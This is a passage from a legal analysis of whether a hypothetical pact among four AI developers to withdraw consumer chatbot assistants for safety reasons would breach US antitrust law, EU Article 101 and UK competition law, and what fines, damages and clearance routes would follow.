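|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog program, 1953–1969 | Joint research and, allegedly, not to race ahead | Federal encouragement | Consent decree | Low |
| Broadcasters' code, 1952–1982 | Fewer and shorter commercial breaks | No order or contract | One rule illegal per se, the rest settled | Moderate |
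| Distillers' ban, 1936–1996 | No liquor advertising on radio, and later on television | None | No known challenge; members dropped it | Moderate |
| Car emissions deal, 2019 | Cleaner cars | Contracts with California | Inquiry closed in 2020, no case | Low |
| Clean Truck Partnership, 2023 | Fewer diesel trucks | One contract with California | FTC inquiry closed in 2025 after written promises | High |
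| Alleged coal agreement | To press coal companies to produce less | None | Vanguard settled; case continues | Moderate |
| Advertisers' brand-safety standards | A common minimum standard for websites | None | Agencies settled; X's suit dismissed, on appeal | Low |

Only the distillers' ban and the car emissions deal led to no settlement or lawsuit, and neither limited how much of its product a company could sell. Enforcers were toughest on the truck deal, in which nearly the whole industry accepted limits on sales. The model agreement covers 95 percent of its market and sets the sales limit at zero, so it is most like the truck deal.

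Government support made less difference than AI developers might hope. The federal government sued the carmakers in 1969 despite its earlier encouragement. California signed both of the later deals, but only the carmakers' deal let the companies sell as many of their existing products as they wanted. The truck makers' protection became doubtful when the federal government overruled California.

Politics probably mattered too, since the three most recent disputes all concern climate policy or the policing of online speech, and the officials who attacked those agreements opposed the causes behind them. Officials who worry about AI might leave a withdrawal agreement alone. But the model agreement lasts five years, which would include a presidential election, and a new administration could sue over an agreement that its predecessor had welcomed.

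## The same agreement under EU and UK competition law

If A, B, C and D stop offering consumer assistants everywhere, European subscribers lose them too, so the agreement must satisfy Article 101 as well as the Sherman Act. Suppose the European market is a copy of the invented American one, with euros in place of dollars. A European regulator or court would first ask whether the agreement restricts competition by object. If it does, the developers cannot argue that the public interest takes it outside the ban, and must instead meet the four conditions of Article 101(3), which are largely about what consumers gain.

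### Slaughterhouses that agreed to close

In 1998 Ireland had 20 beef processors, and a study for the government and the industry concluded that four to six would be enough. It recommended that the companies staying in business compensate the ones that left. In 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93 percent of the market, formed a society to do this. Under its standard contract, companies with about a quarter of the industry's capacity would shut their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years. The companies that stayed would compensate them through a levy of €2 for each animal slaughtered, rising to €11 for each animal above a company's usual number.

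The Irish competition authority sued, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice (ECJ). The judgment, *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), is the nearest thing in EU law to a ruling on a withdrawal agreement. The court held that the scheme restricted competition by object. Even if the processors had only wanted to deal with a crisis in their industry, the court said, that was irrelevant under Article 101(1). Without the scheme, the processors would have had to compete harder or merge to improve their profits. The time limits on their promises made no difference, so the five-year limit in the model agreement would not help the developers.

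The society's best argument was that the ban on agreements to "limit production" covered only cuts in a market's total output, and that beef output would not fall because the remaining plants had plenty of spare capacity. The Court rejected this argument. The four developers could not even make it, because the outsider has only 5 percent of the market, so total output would collapse.

One difference favors the developers, because the Irish scheme was meant to raise the profits of the companies that stayed in the market, whereas none of the four would stay. But in *European Superleague Company* (2023), a football case, the CJEU explained that it treats some cartels so severely because they tend to raise prices or reduce production, which leaves buyers with less supply. On that reasoning, the harm to subscribers would matter even if the developers gained nothing.

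The beef case then went back to Ireland. In 2011 the society dropped its claim to an exemption and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, a summary by the CCPC, the Irish competition regulator.

### Companies that say they would have stayed out anyway

D might say that its assistant was losing money and would have closed regardless. Toshiba made a similar argument about an oral agreement that seven Japanese and European makers of power transformers had between 1999 and 2003. Under it, the Japanese makers would not sell in Europe and the European makers would not sell in Japan. Lexgo's *Court of Justice dismissed Toshiba's appeal in the power transformers cartel case* reports that the European Commission fined Toshiba €13.2 million in 2009. Toshiba replied that the barriers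 to entering the European market were so high that it would never have competed there.

The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in 2016. The competition lawyers Harrison and Silvain explain in *Toshiba v Commission* that the judges held that when companies have plainly shared out markets, a regulator needs to examine the economic background only as far as is strictly necessary. They worried that regulators would use this as an excuse to skip the background altogether. The lower court had also found that the barriers to entry were not insurmountable, and companies rarely promise to stay out of a market they can't enter.

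The ruling matters for firms that have never sold an assistant. The four developers would want any company able to build one quickly to sign the agreement, since it could otherwise take their customers. If such a company, E, signed, it could be liable along with the others even though it has no customers to give up, because European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition from firms that might enter a market.

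A more recent case involved two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero of Germany and Glovo of Spain. Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in July 2018. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025), the companies then agreed not to hire each other's staff and to exchange confidential plans. From January 2020, each kept out of countries where the other was active, and they coordinated their entry into new ones and removed their remaining overlaps by buying and selling businesses. The Commission found that each of these practices restricted competition by object. The companies settled and were fined €329 million, according to Fortune (2025).

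The Commission said that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself, but that these two companies had used the shareholding to collude. This should worry AI developers, because some of them own shares in others, as Google does in Anthropic. If C held a stake in A, it could raise the future of A's assistant at a shareholders' meeting, and the two companies might not see the conversation as a negotiation between rivals.

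### Good aims that do not help

Regulators examine an agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its aims before they call it a restriction by object. The developers would want to cite safety as their aim, but the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) shows how little room there is for that argument. In April 2020, after the pandemic had stopped Portuguese football in mid-season, the clubs agreed not to hire any player who had ended a contract because of the pandemic, and announced this in press releases. Portugal's competition authority held that the agreement was a restriction by object, and the clubs appealed.

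The Court said in April 2026 that such an agreement normally is one, but it let the Portuguese judges decide otherwise in this case. Football clubs can compete properly on the pitch only if their squads stay fairly stable during a season, so the agreement protected competition between teams while reducing competition for players. The Court distinguished this from an agreement that harms competition while pursuing aims that are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint".

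AI safety is probably a neutral aim of that kind. The developers could argue that the race to release new chatbots leaves no room to compete on safety. But unlike the clubs, which were trying to restart their matches, the developers would be ending their competition over chatbots. The Court also said that an emergency like the pandemic does not by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), and the same would apply to a developer who believes that AI is an emergency.

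### Rules for lawyers and swimmers

European law has an exception for agreements that serve the public interest. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* traces it to *Wouters* (2002), a case about a Dutch bar rule that, for ethical reasons, forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule could limit competition but held that it did not breach Article 101(1), because it was a necessary means to a legitimate end. The Court applied the same test in *Meca-Medina* (2006), when two long-distance swimmers challenged anti-doping rules.

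The exception is attractive to AI developers because it lets a court weigh safety directly, without first recasting it as a benefit for customers. Before 2023, lawyers debated whether companies could use the exception for sustainability agreements, such as promises to pollute less. The Dutch competition authority thought the law was too unclear to settle the question.

On December 21, 2023, the Court issued three judgments on sport that narrowed the exception. The best known concerned the Super League, a breakaway football competition that the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA had tried to block. The Court held that the exception never covers a restriction by object. It also described the exception as applying to rules that associations, such as professional or sporting bodies, adopt for ethical or principled reasons.

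The Wolters Kluwer article calls the first of these limits wholly unnecessary. It argues that judges should treat the seriousness of a restriction as one factor when they weigh means against ends, and it raises the question of whether the exception is now practically obsolete. The criticism has force, because a regulator can now exclude any public-interest argument by classifying an agreement as a restriction by object. But the Court repeated the limit in *CD Tondela*, saying that the harm from such restrictions is "too great for it to be regarded as justified and proportionate". The model agreement therefore almost certainly falls outside the exception.

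A professional code might fall outside the prohibition in Article 101(1) TFEU. In *ROGON and Others* (July 2026), on the German football association's rules on players' agents, the CJEU said that a rule can do so even if it affects outsiders who never joined the association. An engineers' code could therefore qualify even though it affects their employers and the public. The engineers would have to show that the code was suited to its aim, that no milder rule would work as well, and that it did not harm competition disproportionately, in particular by eliminating it altogether. A code that allowed only assistants that had passed a safety test could conceivably meet those conditions. A ban on every assistant would have difficulty meeting the last two, and it could not qualify at all if it counted as a restriction by object.

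The engineers would also need a different justification in Europe, because O'Keefe's American argument relies on correcting a market failure. A week after *ROGON*, the Court ruled on FIFA's own rules for agents. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* reports that FIFA had defended some of these rules as correcting market anomalies, and that the Court rejected this justification as a purely economic aim. Protecting players from unethical agents could be a valid justification. In Europe, the engineers should therefore argue that their agreement protects people from harm, and avoid economic arguments.

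### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

An agreement must meet all four conditions of Article 101(3). It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable, and it must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Three earlier agreements to stop selling a product show how regulators apply these conditions.

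The best precedent for the developers is the washing-machine agreement that the Commission exempted in decision 2000/475/EC. Through their trade association, CECED, manufacturers and importers with more than 90 percent of European sales agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines, which made up 10 to 11 percent of sales. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition but accepted that lower electricity use, and so less pollution from power stations, was a genuine benefit.

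This helps the developers, because avoiding harm can count as progress. But the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the Horizontal Guidelines, require benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable. The Commission could calculate how much electricity an efficient machine saves. The developers might have reasonable figures for fraud, but they would have nothing comparable for the chance that a chatbot contributes to a catastrophe.

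**A fair share for consumers.** Efficient washing machines cost more to buy, but the Commission estimated that savings on electricity would cover the extra cost within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost.

Two Dutch agreements failed on this point. In one, energy companies planned in 2013 to close five old coal-fired power plants, with about a tenth of the country's generating capacity, as part of a national energy pact. The Dutch competition authority estimated that the closures would cost electricity users €75 million a year and produce cleaner air worth only €30 million a year. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because the plants' emission permits would have passed to other polluters in the EU. Likewise, if subscribers moved to the outsider or to a foreign chatbot, the authority would have good reason to give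 no credit for the harm that the four had stopped causing.

The other agreement was the "Chicken of Tomorrow", under which Dutch supermarkets, farmers and processors would have replaced ordinary chicken with meat from birds that had better lives. The authority surveyed shoppers and reported in 2015 that they would pay €0.82 more per kilogram for the improvements, which would cost €1.46 per kilogram.

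| Agreement | What would leave the market | Cost to buyers | Benefit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machines | The least efficient machines, 10 to 11 percent of sales | A higher purchase price | Savings that repaid buyers in 9 to 40 months, plus cleaner air | Exempted |
| Dutch coal plants | Five plants, about 10 percent of capacity | €75 million a year | €30 million a year | Failed |
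| Chicken of Tomorrow | Ordinary supermarket chicken | €1.46 per kilogram | €0.82 per kilogram | Failed |
| Model agreement (invented) | Assistants with 95 percent of subscriptions | €4.75 billion a year | About €2.1 billion a year | Would fail |

The last row depends on an assumption about who benefits. If assistants cause €10 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over 450 million Europeans, the 95 million people who lose their assistants would avoid about a fifth of it, or €2.1 billion, but they would lose €4.75 billion in value. The Commission's guidelines allow companies to count "collective benefits", which reach society as a whole, only if the people who buy the product substantially overlap with those who benefit and the buyers' share of the benefits makes up for their losses. The guidelines give the example of drivers who buy cleaner fuel and also breathe cleaner air.

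This is still more favourable to the developers than American law, under which a judge might refuse to consider a safety benefit that does not come from competition. The Commission could in principle count the part of that benefit that reaches subscribers, if the developers could prove it.

The developers might also commission a survey, as the Dutch authority did. It would not help to ask subscribers what they would pay to lose only their own assistant, but asking what they would pay for everyone to lose theirs might. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to close their own account while others kept theirs, but would have paid $28 to have everyone's accounts closed, including their own. If people felt the same way about chatbots, perhaps because they use them only to keep up with classmates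 or colleagues, the developers would have a case. The comparison is doubtful, though, because much of TikTok's appeal comes from friends being on it, which is far less true of a chatbot used to check spelling.

The argument that no firm can risk leaving the market first is stronger in Europe than in America. In its guidelines, the Commission recognizes that an agreement can be indispensable when a company acting alone would lose customers to less scrupulous rivals. The four developers could use this reasoning almost unchanged.

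The developers would still have to explain why a less restrictive agreement would not work and why existing law is not enough. The Commission says that companies usually don't need an agreement to achieve what legislation already requires of them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, so they could not easily argue that only a joint withdrawal would protect people from manipulation.

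Another difficulty, which a regulator would certainly bring up, is that the aims of the chicken and coal agreements were met without them. When the Dutch authority looked again in 2020, it found that supermarkets had separately improved their chicken beyond the standards the failed agreement would have required. The Dutch government closed the coal plants by imposing efficiency requirements. Neither outcome proves that the same would happen with AI.

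To be exempt, an agreement must leave some competition in place. The washing-machine makers still competed on price, brand and performance, and customers could buy any of their better machines. The model agreement would end all competition between the four developers and leave one small company with the whole market. It would probably fail on this condition even if the developers met the other three.

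The EU also has a standing exemption for specialization agreements, in which a company agrees with a competitor to stop making a product and buy it from that competitor instead. It applies only if the parties together have no more than 20 percent of the market. The four developers have 95 percent and would not be buying assistants from anyone. Without an exemption, Article 101(2) makes the agreement automatically void, so A could not get a European court to enforce a penalty against C for returning early.

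### Holding back a safety feature

An agreement can be a cartel even if it takes no product off the market. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel with Daimler, which was not fined because it had reported the cartel. All three cleaned diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. In technical meetings over about five years, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. The Commission said they could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so.

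This was the first time the Commission had condemned a cartel that restricted only technical development, and it reduced the fines because the case was novel. The decision is a closer precedent for an agreement to slow AI progress than for one to close assistants. Article 101(1) lists limits on "technical development" separately from limits on production, and closing assistants would count as a limit on production. The cartel's conduct also resembles the allegations in the American smog case of 1969, but this time the regulator found an infringement.

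AI developers can also take some encouragement from the case. The carmakers were hiding how much better they could do, whereas developers who agreed on a minimum standard would each still be free to exceed it. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation had been lawful, including common quality standards for AdBlue.

Hua and Belfield reached a similar view in *AI & Antitrust* before the decision came out. They examine fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers, from sharing information about incidents to OpenAI's Assist Clause, and conclude that careful drafting can avoid serious problems under EU law. They describe responsible development as "an essential competitive parameter", meaning something companies compete on. That description counts in favor of shared testing and against the model agreement.

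Some of Hua and Belfield's long-term proposals would have companies make promises now and carry them out only when AI is far more advanced. Developers could likewise agree today to close their assistants once a certain danger appears. But because a restriction by object needs no proof of effects, the promise could be unlawful long before any assistant closed. Hua and Belfield also wrote before the sports judgments of 2023, which made it harder to keep an agreement outside Article 101(1) by appealing to the public interest.

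### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The chapter on sustainability agreements in the Horizontal Guidelines covers more than the environment. The Commission's examples of sustainability include respect for human rights, resilient infrastructure, healthier food and animal welfare. AI safety is not on the list, but if animal welfare can count, protecting people from manipulation by AI has a fair claim to count as well.

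The chapter even discusses agreements to phase out or withdraw products, with plastics and fossil fuels as examples. It treats many of these as sustainability standards and offers them a safe harbor, which is a promise that conduct meeting stated conditions is unlikely to cause a problem. There are six conditions:

- The process for setting the standard is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
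- Companies that don't want to adopt the standard are free to ignore it.
- Companies that adopt it can go further if they wish.
- They exchange no sensitive commercial information beyond what the standard needs.
- Everyone has effective and equal access to the standard.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies that adopt it have no more than 20 percent of any market it affects.

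A common safety test for assistants could meet these conditions, although four developers with 95 percent of the market would have to show that the test did not raise prices much or make assistants noticeably worse. The model agreement meets hardly any of them. A developer that has promised not to sell assistants is not free to ignore the promise, and losing the product is about the largest reduction in quality a subscriber could face.

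The Commission presumably had in mind companies that replace a product with a cleaner one. People who can't buy a plastic bag can buy a paper one, but most subscribers would have no other assistant to use. The developers would have a better chance if they replaced their general assistants with limited ones, such as ones that refuse to act as a friend or therapist.

### Counting everyone's benefit in Britain

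After leaving the EU, the UK kept the wording of Article 101, including a version of the four conditions, in its Competition Act. British courts generally follow EU judgments from before 2021, including the beef and Toshiba rulings. They may consider later judgments but don't have to follow them. A developer could therefore argue in a British court that the limits the Court of Justice placed on the public-interest exception in 2023 don't apply, though it would still have to persuade the judge that the exception should cover an agreement to close a market.

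The more important difference is in the Green Agreements Guidance, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in October 2023. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA will count the benefits to all UK consumers, including people who never buy the product. It also will not take action against companies that discussed their green agreement with it beforehand, as long as the CMA raised no concerns or the companies dealt with any it did raise.

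Under that approach, all €10 billion of avoided harm in the invented example would count, against a loss of €4.75 billion. The developers would then meet the condition they failed under the EU's method, but the agreement would still eliminate competition.

The CMA confined this approach to climate change. Parties to other environmental agreements, such as ones to protect wildlife, must show that the product's own buyers benefit. The CMA justified the exception by the scale of the threat, the strength of public concern and the UK's binding commitments to cut emissions. Someone worried about AI could make the first two arguments with some conviction, but the UK has no binding target for AI risk.

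Ministers can go further than the CMA because the Competition Act lets them exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. The EU treaties give the Commission no equivalent power.

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have said publicly how it would treat an agreement to slow AI development, let alone one to withdraw assistants. Developers can ask the Commission, which has offered informal guidance letters on new questions since 2022. In July 2025 it issued one to port operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together. Those operators went on competing for ships, whereas developers that agreed to withdraw their assistants would stop competing to offer them.

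## Who can sue and what a breach costs

If A, B, C and D withdrew together without an exemption, several enforcers could each bring a case over the same agreement without needing another's permission.

| Who can act | What they can seek |
|---|---|
| Justice Department, criminal case | Prison for executives, and fines for them and their companies |
| Justice Department, civil case | A court order ending the agreement, and treble damages if the government lost money as a customer |
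| FTC | An order to stop, with penalties for disobeying it |
| State attorneys general | Treble damages for their residents, and court orders |
| Subscribers and businesses | Treble damages, court orders and their lawyers' fees |
| European Commission, and national authorities in the EU and UK | Orders to stop, and fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover |

### Why a friendly agency is not enough

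If Justice Department officials told the developers they approved of the agreement, their approval would not bind anyone else. The *Clayton Act* of 1914 gives state attorneys general and private plaintiffs their own right to sue. Under the act, an FTC order does not "relieve or absolve any person from any liability". Even in a clearance letter, the department states only its own intentions.

States can continue an antitrust case after the Justice Department settles, as they did against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The department and 39 states had accused it of monopolizing parts of the live-music business. According to Paul Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*, the department settled mid-trial in March 2026 without making the company sell Ticketmaster. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia continued the case, and on April 15 a jury found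 for them on every claim. Law360's *AGs' Win Over Live Nation Leaves DOJ Watching From The Side* (2026) reports that antitrust observers saw the verdict as a sign of the states' growing independence. Live Nation was still contesting the verdict in November. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, also lists a separate FTC case and class actions by fans against the company.

That case was about one company's monopoly, but the same enforcers would be equally free to challenge a withdrawal agreement. A state whose residents had lost their assistants might be more willing to sue than the federal government.

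A later administration would also have time to change course. The government generally has five years after a conspiracy ends to bring criminal charges. If the model agreement ran from January 2027 to December 2031, prosecutors could bring charges until the end of 2036, under a president elected in 2032. Political appointees have a say in such decisions. Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, argued in September 2026 that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*.

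The current administration may not be friendly to such agreements. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

### Prison and fines

A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony. The maximum penalties are ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a $100 million fine for a company.

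Large cartels can often be fined more than $100 million, because the U.S. Code (2011) allows a fine of up to twice the offenders' gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greater. The four developers would gain little because they would give up $19 billion a year in sales, so prosecutors would use the victims' loss. If subscribers lost $3 billion, the maximum fine would be $6 billion.

Prosecutors would have trouble obtaining the alternative fine. A judge can decline to impose it if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing, and since 2012 the Supreme Court has required a jury to find the facts that raise a fine above the ordinary maximum. Here prosecutors would have to prove to the jury, beyond reasonable doubt, the value of chatbots that were never offered for sale.

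A criminal case against a published safety pact seems unlikely. The Justice Department mostly saves criminal charges for plain price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, and its antitrust manual advises caution where a case raises truly novel issues. But hiding the agreement to avoid a lawsuit would make prosecution much more likely. Each developer would also have to worry that another would confess, because the first member of a secret cartel to do so can usually escape prosecution.

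### One firm can owe everything

Treble damages are the larger threat in the United States. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a court found the agreement had cost each of the 100 million subscribers $30. The court would have to triple the $3 billion in damages to $9 billion, and the developers would also pay the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Plaintiffs can collect the full damages from any one member of an illegal agreement, and a member that pays more than its share cannot make the others reimburse it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled out such reimbursement in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). A buyer of ready-mix concrete in the New Orleans area had sued Texas Industries for fixing prices, and Texas Industries asked the court to make the other suspected producers share any damages. The justices unanimously refused. They found no such right in the antitrust statutes and said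 Congress had meant to punish wrongdoers with treble damages, not to reduce their liability.

The second column of this table divides the $9 billion in proportion to each firm's US assistant sales before the withdrawal, which is how the firms might have shared it. The last column shows the EU limit, discussed below.

| Firm | Share of the $9 billion, if the firms split it by sales | Most that plaintiffs could collect from it | EU maximum fine |
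|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.8 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| B | $2.4 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| C | $1.9 billion | $9 billion | $40 billion |
| D | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion |

The plaintiffs can collect the $9 billion only once, but they choose whom to collect it from. That sum is 45 percent of D's annual worldwide turnover, and the product at issue had brought D $2 billion a year.

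Settlements leave the remaining defendants worse off, because courts treble the damages before subtracting what other defendants have already paid. If A, B and C settled for a total of $2 billion, D alone would face the remaining $7 billion. Lawyers who opposed sharing in *Texas Industries* compared joining a cartel under this rule to "Russian roulette", and thought the danger would make companies think hard before joining. The danger also gives a small company a strong reason to settle even when the case against it is weak. Defendants often reduce the danger by signing a private contract to split any judgment, and D should insist on one if it joins at all.

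The $30 could easily be too low. By the earlier estimate, subscribers would lose $17.25 billion of value over five years. Trebled, that is $51.75 billion, more than two and a half times D's turnover. The $30 could also be far too high, because plaintiffs may not be able to recover most of that value.

### Fines in Europe

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its whole group's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision. For C, whose consumer assistant is a sideline, the maximum fine would be $40 billion, ten times what the assistant earned in the United States. C would face more legal risk in Europe than the other developers, although the assistant matters least to its business.

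These are ceilings, and actual fines are usually far lower. The Commission normally takes a percentage of a company's sales of the product in its last full year in the cartel and multiplies it by the number of years the company took part. Developers that had agreed not to offer consumer assistants would have no such sales. The Commission had a similar difficulty with Toshiba, which sold no transformers in Europe, so it used Toshiba's share of sales in Europe and Japan together. For the developers, it could presumably use sales from the year before they withdrew.

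National authorities in the EU can also enforce Article 101, but they must give way if the Commission takes up the case. The UK's authority does not have to give way, so it could add its own fine, also up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. European customers can sue for compensation, but not for three times their loss. As in the US, each cartel member is generally liable for the whole loss, but in Europe one that pays more than its share can recover from the others. In that respect D would be safer in a European court than in an American one.

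### Customers who could not buy anything

To win damages in the United States, a plaintiff has to show more than a violation and a loss. The loss must come from the harm to competition that made the conduct illegal, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Antitrust Standing Room Only* explains. The Supreme Court established this "antitrust injury" requirement in a 1977 case against Brunswick, a bowling equipment maker that had taken over failing alleys and kept them open. Rival alleys sued because they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed. The Court rejected their claim, since their loss came from increased competition. X could not show antitrust injury in its suit against the advertisers.

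The outsider would fail this test if it complained only that it could not serve all its new customers. It would have a much better claim if the four developers had agreed to deny it access to their models.

Subscribers should be able to show antitrust injury, the kind of harm the law exists to prevent, because they would lose their assistants through an agreement among rivals to stop competing. The best precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Glen Holly Entertainment v. Tektronix* (2003). Two makers of digital film-editing systems had formed an alliance under which one of them stopped making its system. A company that rented out that system sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case for lack of antitrust injury. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it, reasoning that the agreement had taken away a choice customers would otherwise have had.

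The company in *Glen Holly* could try to count its lost rental income, but most subscribers would have no such loss. *The Illinois Brick Damages Edifice* explains that federal damages in a price-fixing case are normally overcharges on actual purchases. Someone who was paying $200 for an assistant and can no longer buy it has not been overcharged. If the assistant was worth $250 to her, she is $50 worse off, and courts are reluctant to award that difference. They would also have to guess who would have subscribed next year and what the assistant would have been worth to them.

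In *Montreal Trading Ltd. v. Amax Inc.* (1981), a Canadian trading company claimed that American potash producers had refused to sell to it and had deliberately limited production to raise prices. The company lost before a jury, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the verdict. Lawyers cite the case for the idea that people who bought nothing usually cannot collect damages for a cut in production.

In *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation (2025)*, filed in October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers allege that a secret agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI inflated ChatGPT's prices. Whatever the merits of that claim, they can document what they paid. They also seem to meet the federal requirement that plaintiffs have bought directly from a company that broke the law. Hovenkamp's *Apple v. Pepper* discusses a Supreme Court decision that treated iPhone users as direct purchasers from Apple when they bought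 apps in its store. By that logic, a subscriber who had paid for A's assistant through an app store might count as the store's customer rather than A's.

A few groups could prove a loss. Businesses that had built products on the assistants could claim lost profits, as in *Glen Holly*. The outsider's 5 million customers might pay more, but American courts disagree about whether cartel members owe anything to the customers of a company that never joined. An award of the $3 billion in the example would therefore require a court to be unusually generous to people who had bought nothing.

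State attorneys general would have some of the same difficulties. They can sue for three times their residents' losses. The Clayton Act lets them prove the total by statistical sampling, but only after a finding that the defendants fixed prices. According to *Federal Law*, a legal reference work, a state also cannot claim damages for general harm to its economy, although it can ask a court to prevent that harm.

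A court order is much easier to get than damages. The Clayton Act lets anyone facing "threatened loss or damage" from a violation ask for one. Plaintiffs must still show that the threatened harm is an antitrust injury, but they do not have to prove its dollar value. If A, B, C and D announced in March that their assistants would close on June 30, subscribers could ask a judge to block the agreement before it took effect. To win an order that quickly, they would need to show that money could not make up for the loss, and the difficulty of putting a dollar value on a lost chatbot would help them show this.

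A judge would probably bar the firms from carrying out their agreement rather than order them to sell chatbots. Each firm could still decide on its own to leave the market. But without the agreement, A would expect C to stay and take its customers, so most or all of the assistants would probably remain on sale. Developers who care about safety may be more likely to lose the agreement this way than to face a $9 billion judgment.

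### Whether fear of lawsuits prevents cooperation

Antitrust penalties are meant to deter agreements like this one. If they also deter developers from lawful work, such as testing each other's models, safety would suffer. In *Texas Industries* the Supreme Court acknowledged that severe penalties could chill "wholly legitimate business agreements", but it offered no evidence of how often this happens.

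The evidence that fear of antitrust liability keeps AI companies from cooperating on safety is almost entirely assertion. In the two clearest statements, Amodei asked for a waiver and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. Both men run companies that would benefit from a looser rule or from looking responsible, and neither named a safety project that his company had dropped on legal advice. The companies' conduct suggests that the fear is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an exemption, and the weeks of joint work before *Buist* also went ahead without one. Lawyers may still have stopped other cooperation before anyone heard of it.

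In other industries, alliances have closed or lost members after antitrust challenges, before any court found that they had broken the law. The advertisers' alliance on brand safety closed within days of X's lawsuit. In 2023 the insurer Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, whose members had promised to reduce the emissions linked to the businesses they insure, and said that antitrust risk left little room for acting together. Twenty-three state attorneys general then wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and within months more than half of the members had left.

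Both groups were also under political attack, so companies may have cited legal risk as a convenient reason to leave. Still, companies facing the threat of a case gave up cooperation that might well have been lawful. Neither group had asked its members to stop selling a product, so developers considering a joint withdrawal would have more to fear than those companies did.

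## Getting clearance under existing US law

American companies that want to work with a rival can sometimes get legal protection before they start. Miller observes that the routes differ in how much protection they give and how closely officials watch the work. Congress and the agencies built them mostly for joint research, technical standards and emergencies. The model agreement fits these routes badly, although several suit shared safety testing well.

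### Asking the agencies first

A, B, C and D could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on their plan. They would file a written request with the relevant documents before carrying out any of the plan, because the department reviews only future conduct. According to Felstead, the department can give one of three answers, which are that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue.

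The Justice Department may change its mind after giving a favorable answer, but according to its regulations, it has never brought a criminal case after giving one when the companies had disclosed everything. A favorable answer would therefore nearly remove the threat of prison for executives, but it would not stop subscribers or states from seeking treble damages.

The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way and protect companies a little more. The commissioners advise on novel questions and on matters of significant public interest, and a plan to close most of the country's chatbots would surely be both. If they approve a plan and later withdraw their approval, the commission promises not to pursue a company for what it did in good faith in the meantime, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told. Advice from the commission's staff does not carry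 this promise.

According to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, both procedures often take months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. The agencies can move faster. Early in the pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Delay would matter less for an agreement to withdraw assistants, because the four firms could keep selling them while they waited.

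The developers' main difficulty would be that the Justice Department would very probably threaten to sue or decline to answer. In 2020 the department cleared Avanci, a platform that licenses 5G patents on behalf of many owners. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* points out that the department treated each owner's continuing freedom to license its patents separately as a key safeguard. The model agreement has no such safeguard, because each firm would give up its freedom to sell an assistant.

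A refusal would leave the firms worse off than if they had never asked, because the department publishes requests along with its replies. If D closed its assistant on its own a year later, the subscribers' lawyers could produce the published request, in which D had proposed to leave together with its three rivals. Few judges would readily believe that D had decided alone.

Felstead suspects that a similar worry explains why no leading AI developer had asked for a review by the time he wrote in 2025. If the department declined to state its intentions, the developers would be less certain than before and might fear an investigation. He suggests that the department invite them to apply.

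Several of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled in November 2026 also favored review letters or advisory opinions, and one asked for prompt replies. Another thought a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. The experts were advising on slowing the release of new AI, not on closing existing products.

The agencies have given mixed signals. In September 2026 a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, which sounds like an invitation to apply for clearance (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). But in the same month FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs,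 Antitrust Shield*).

### Guidelines that the agencies withdrew

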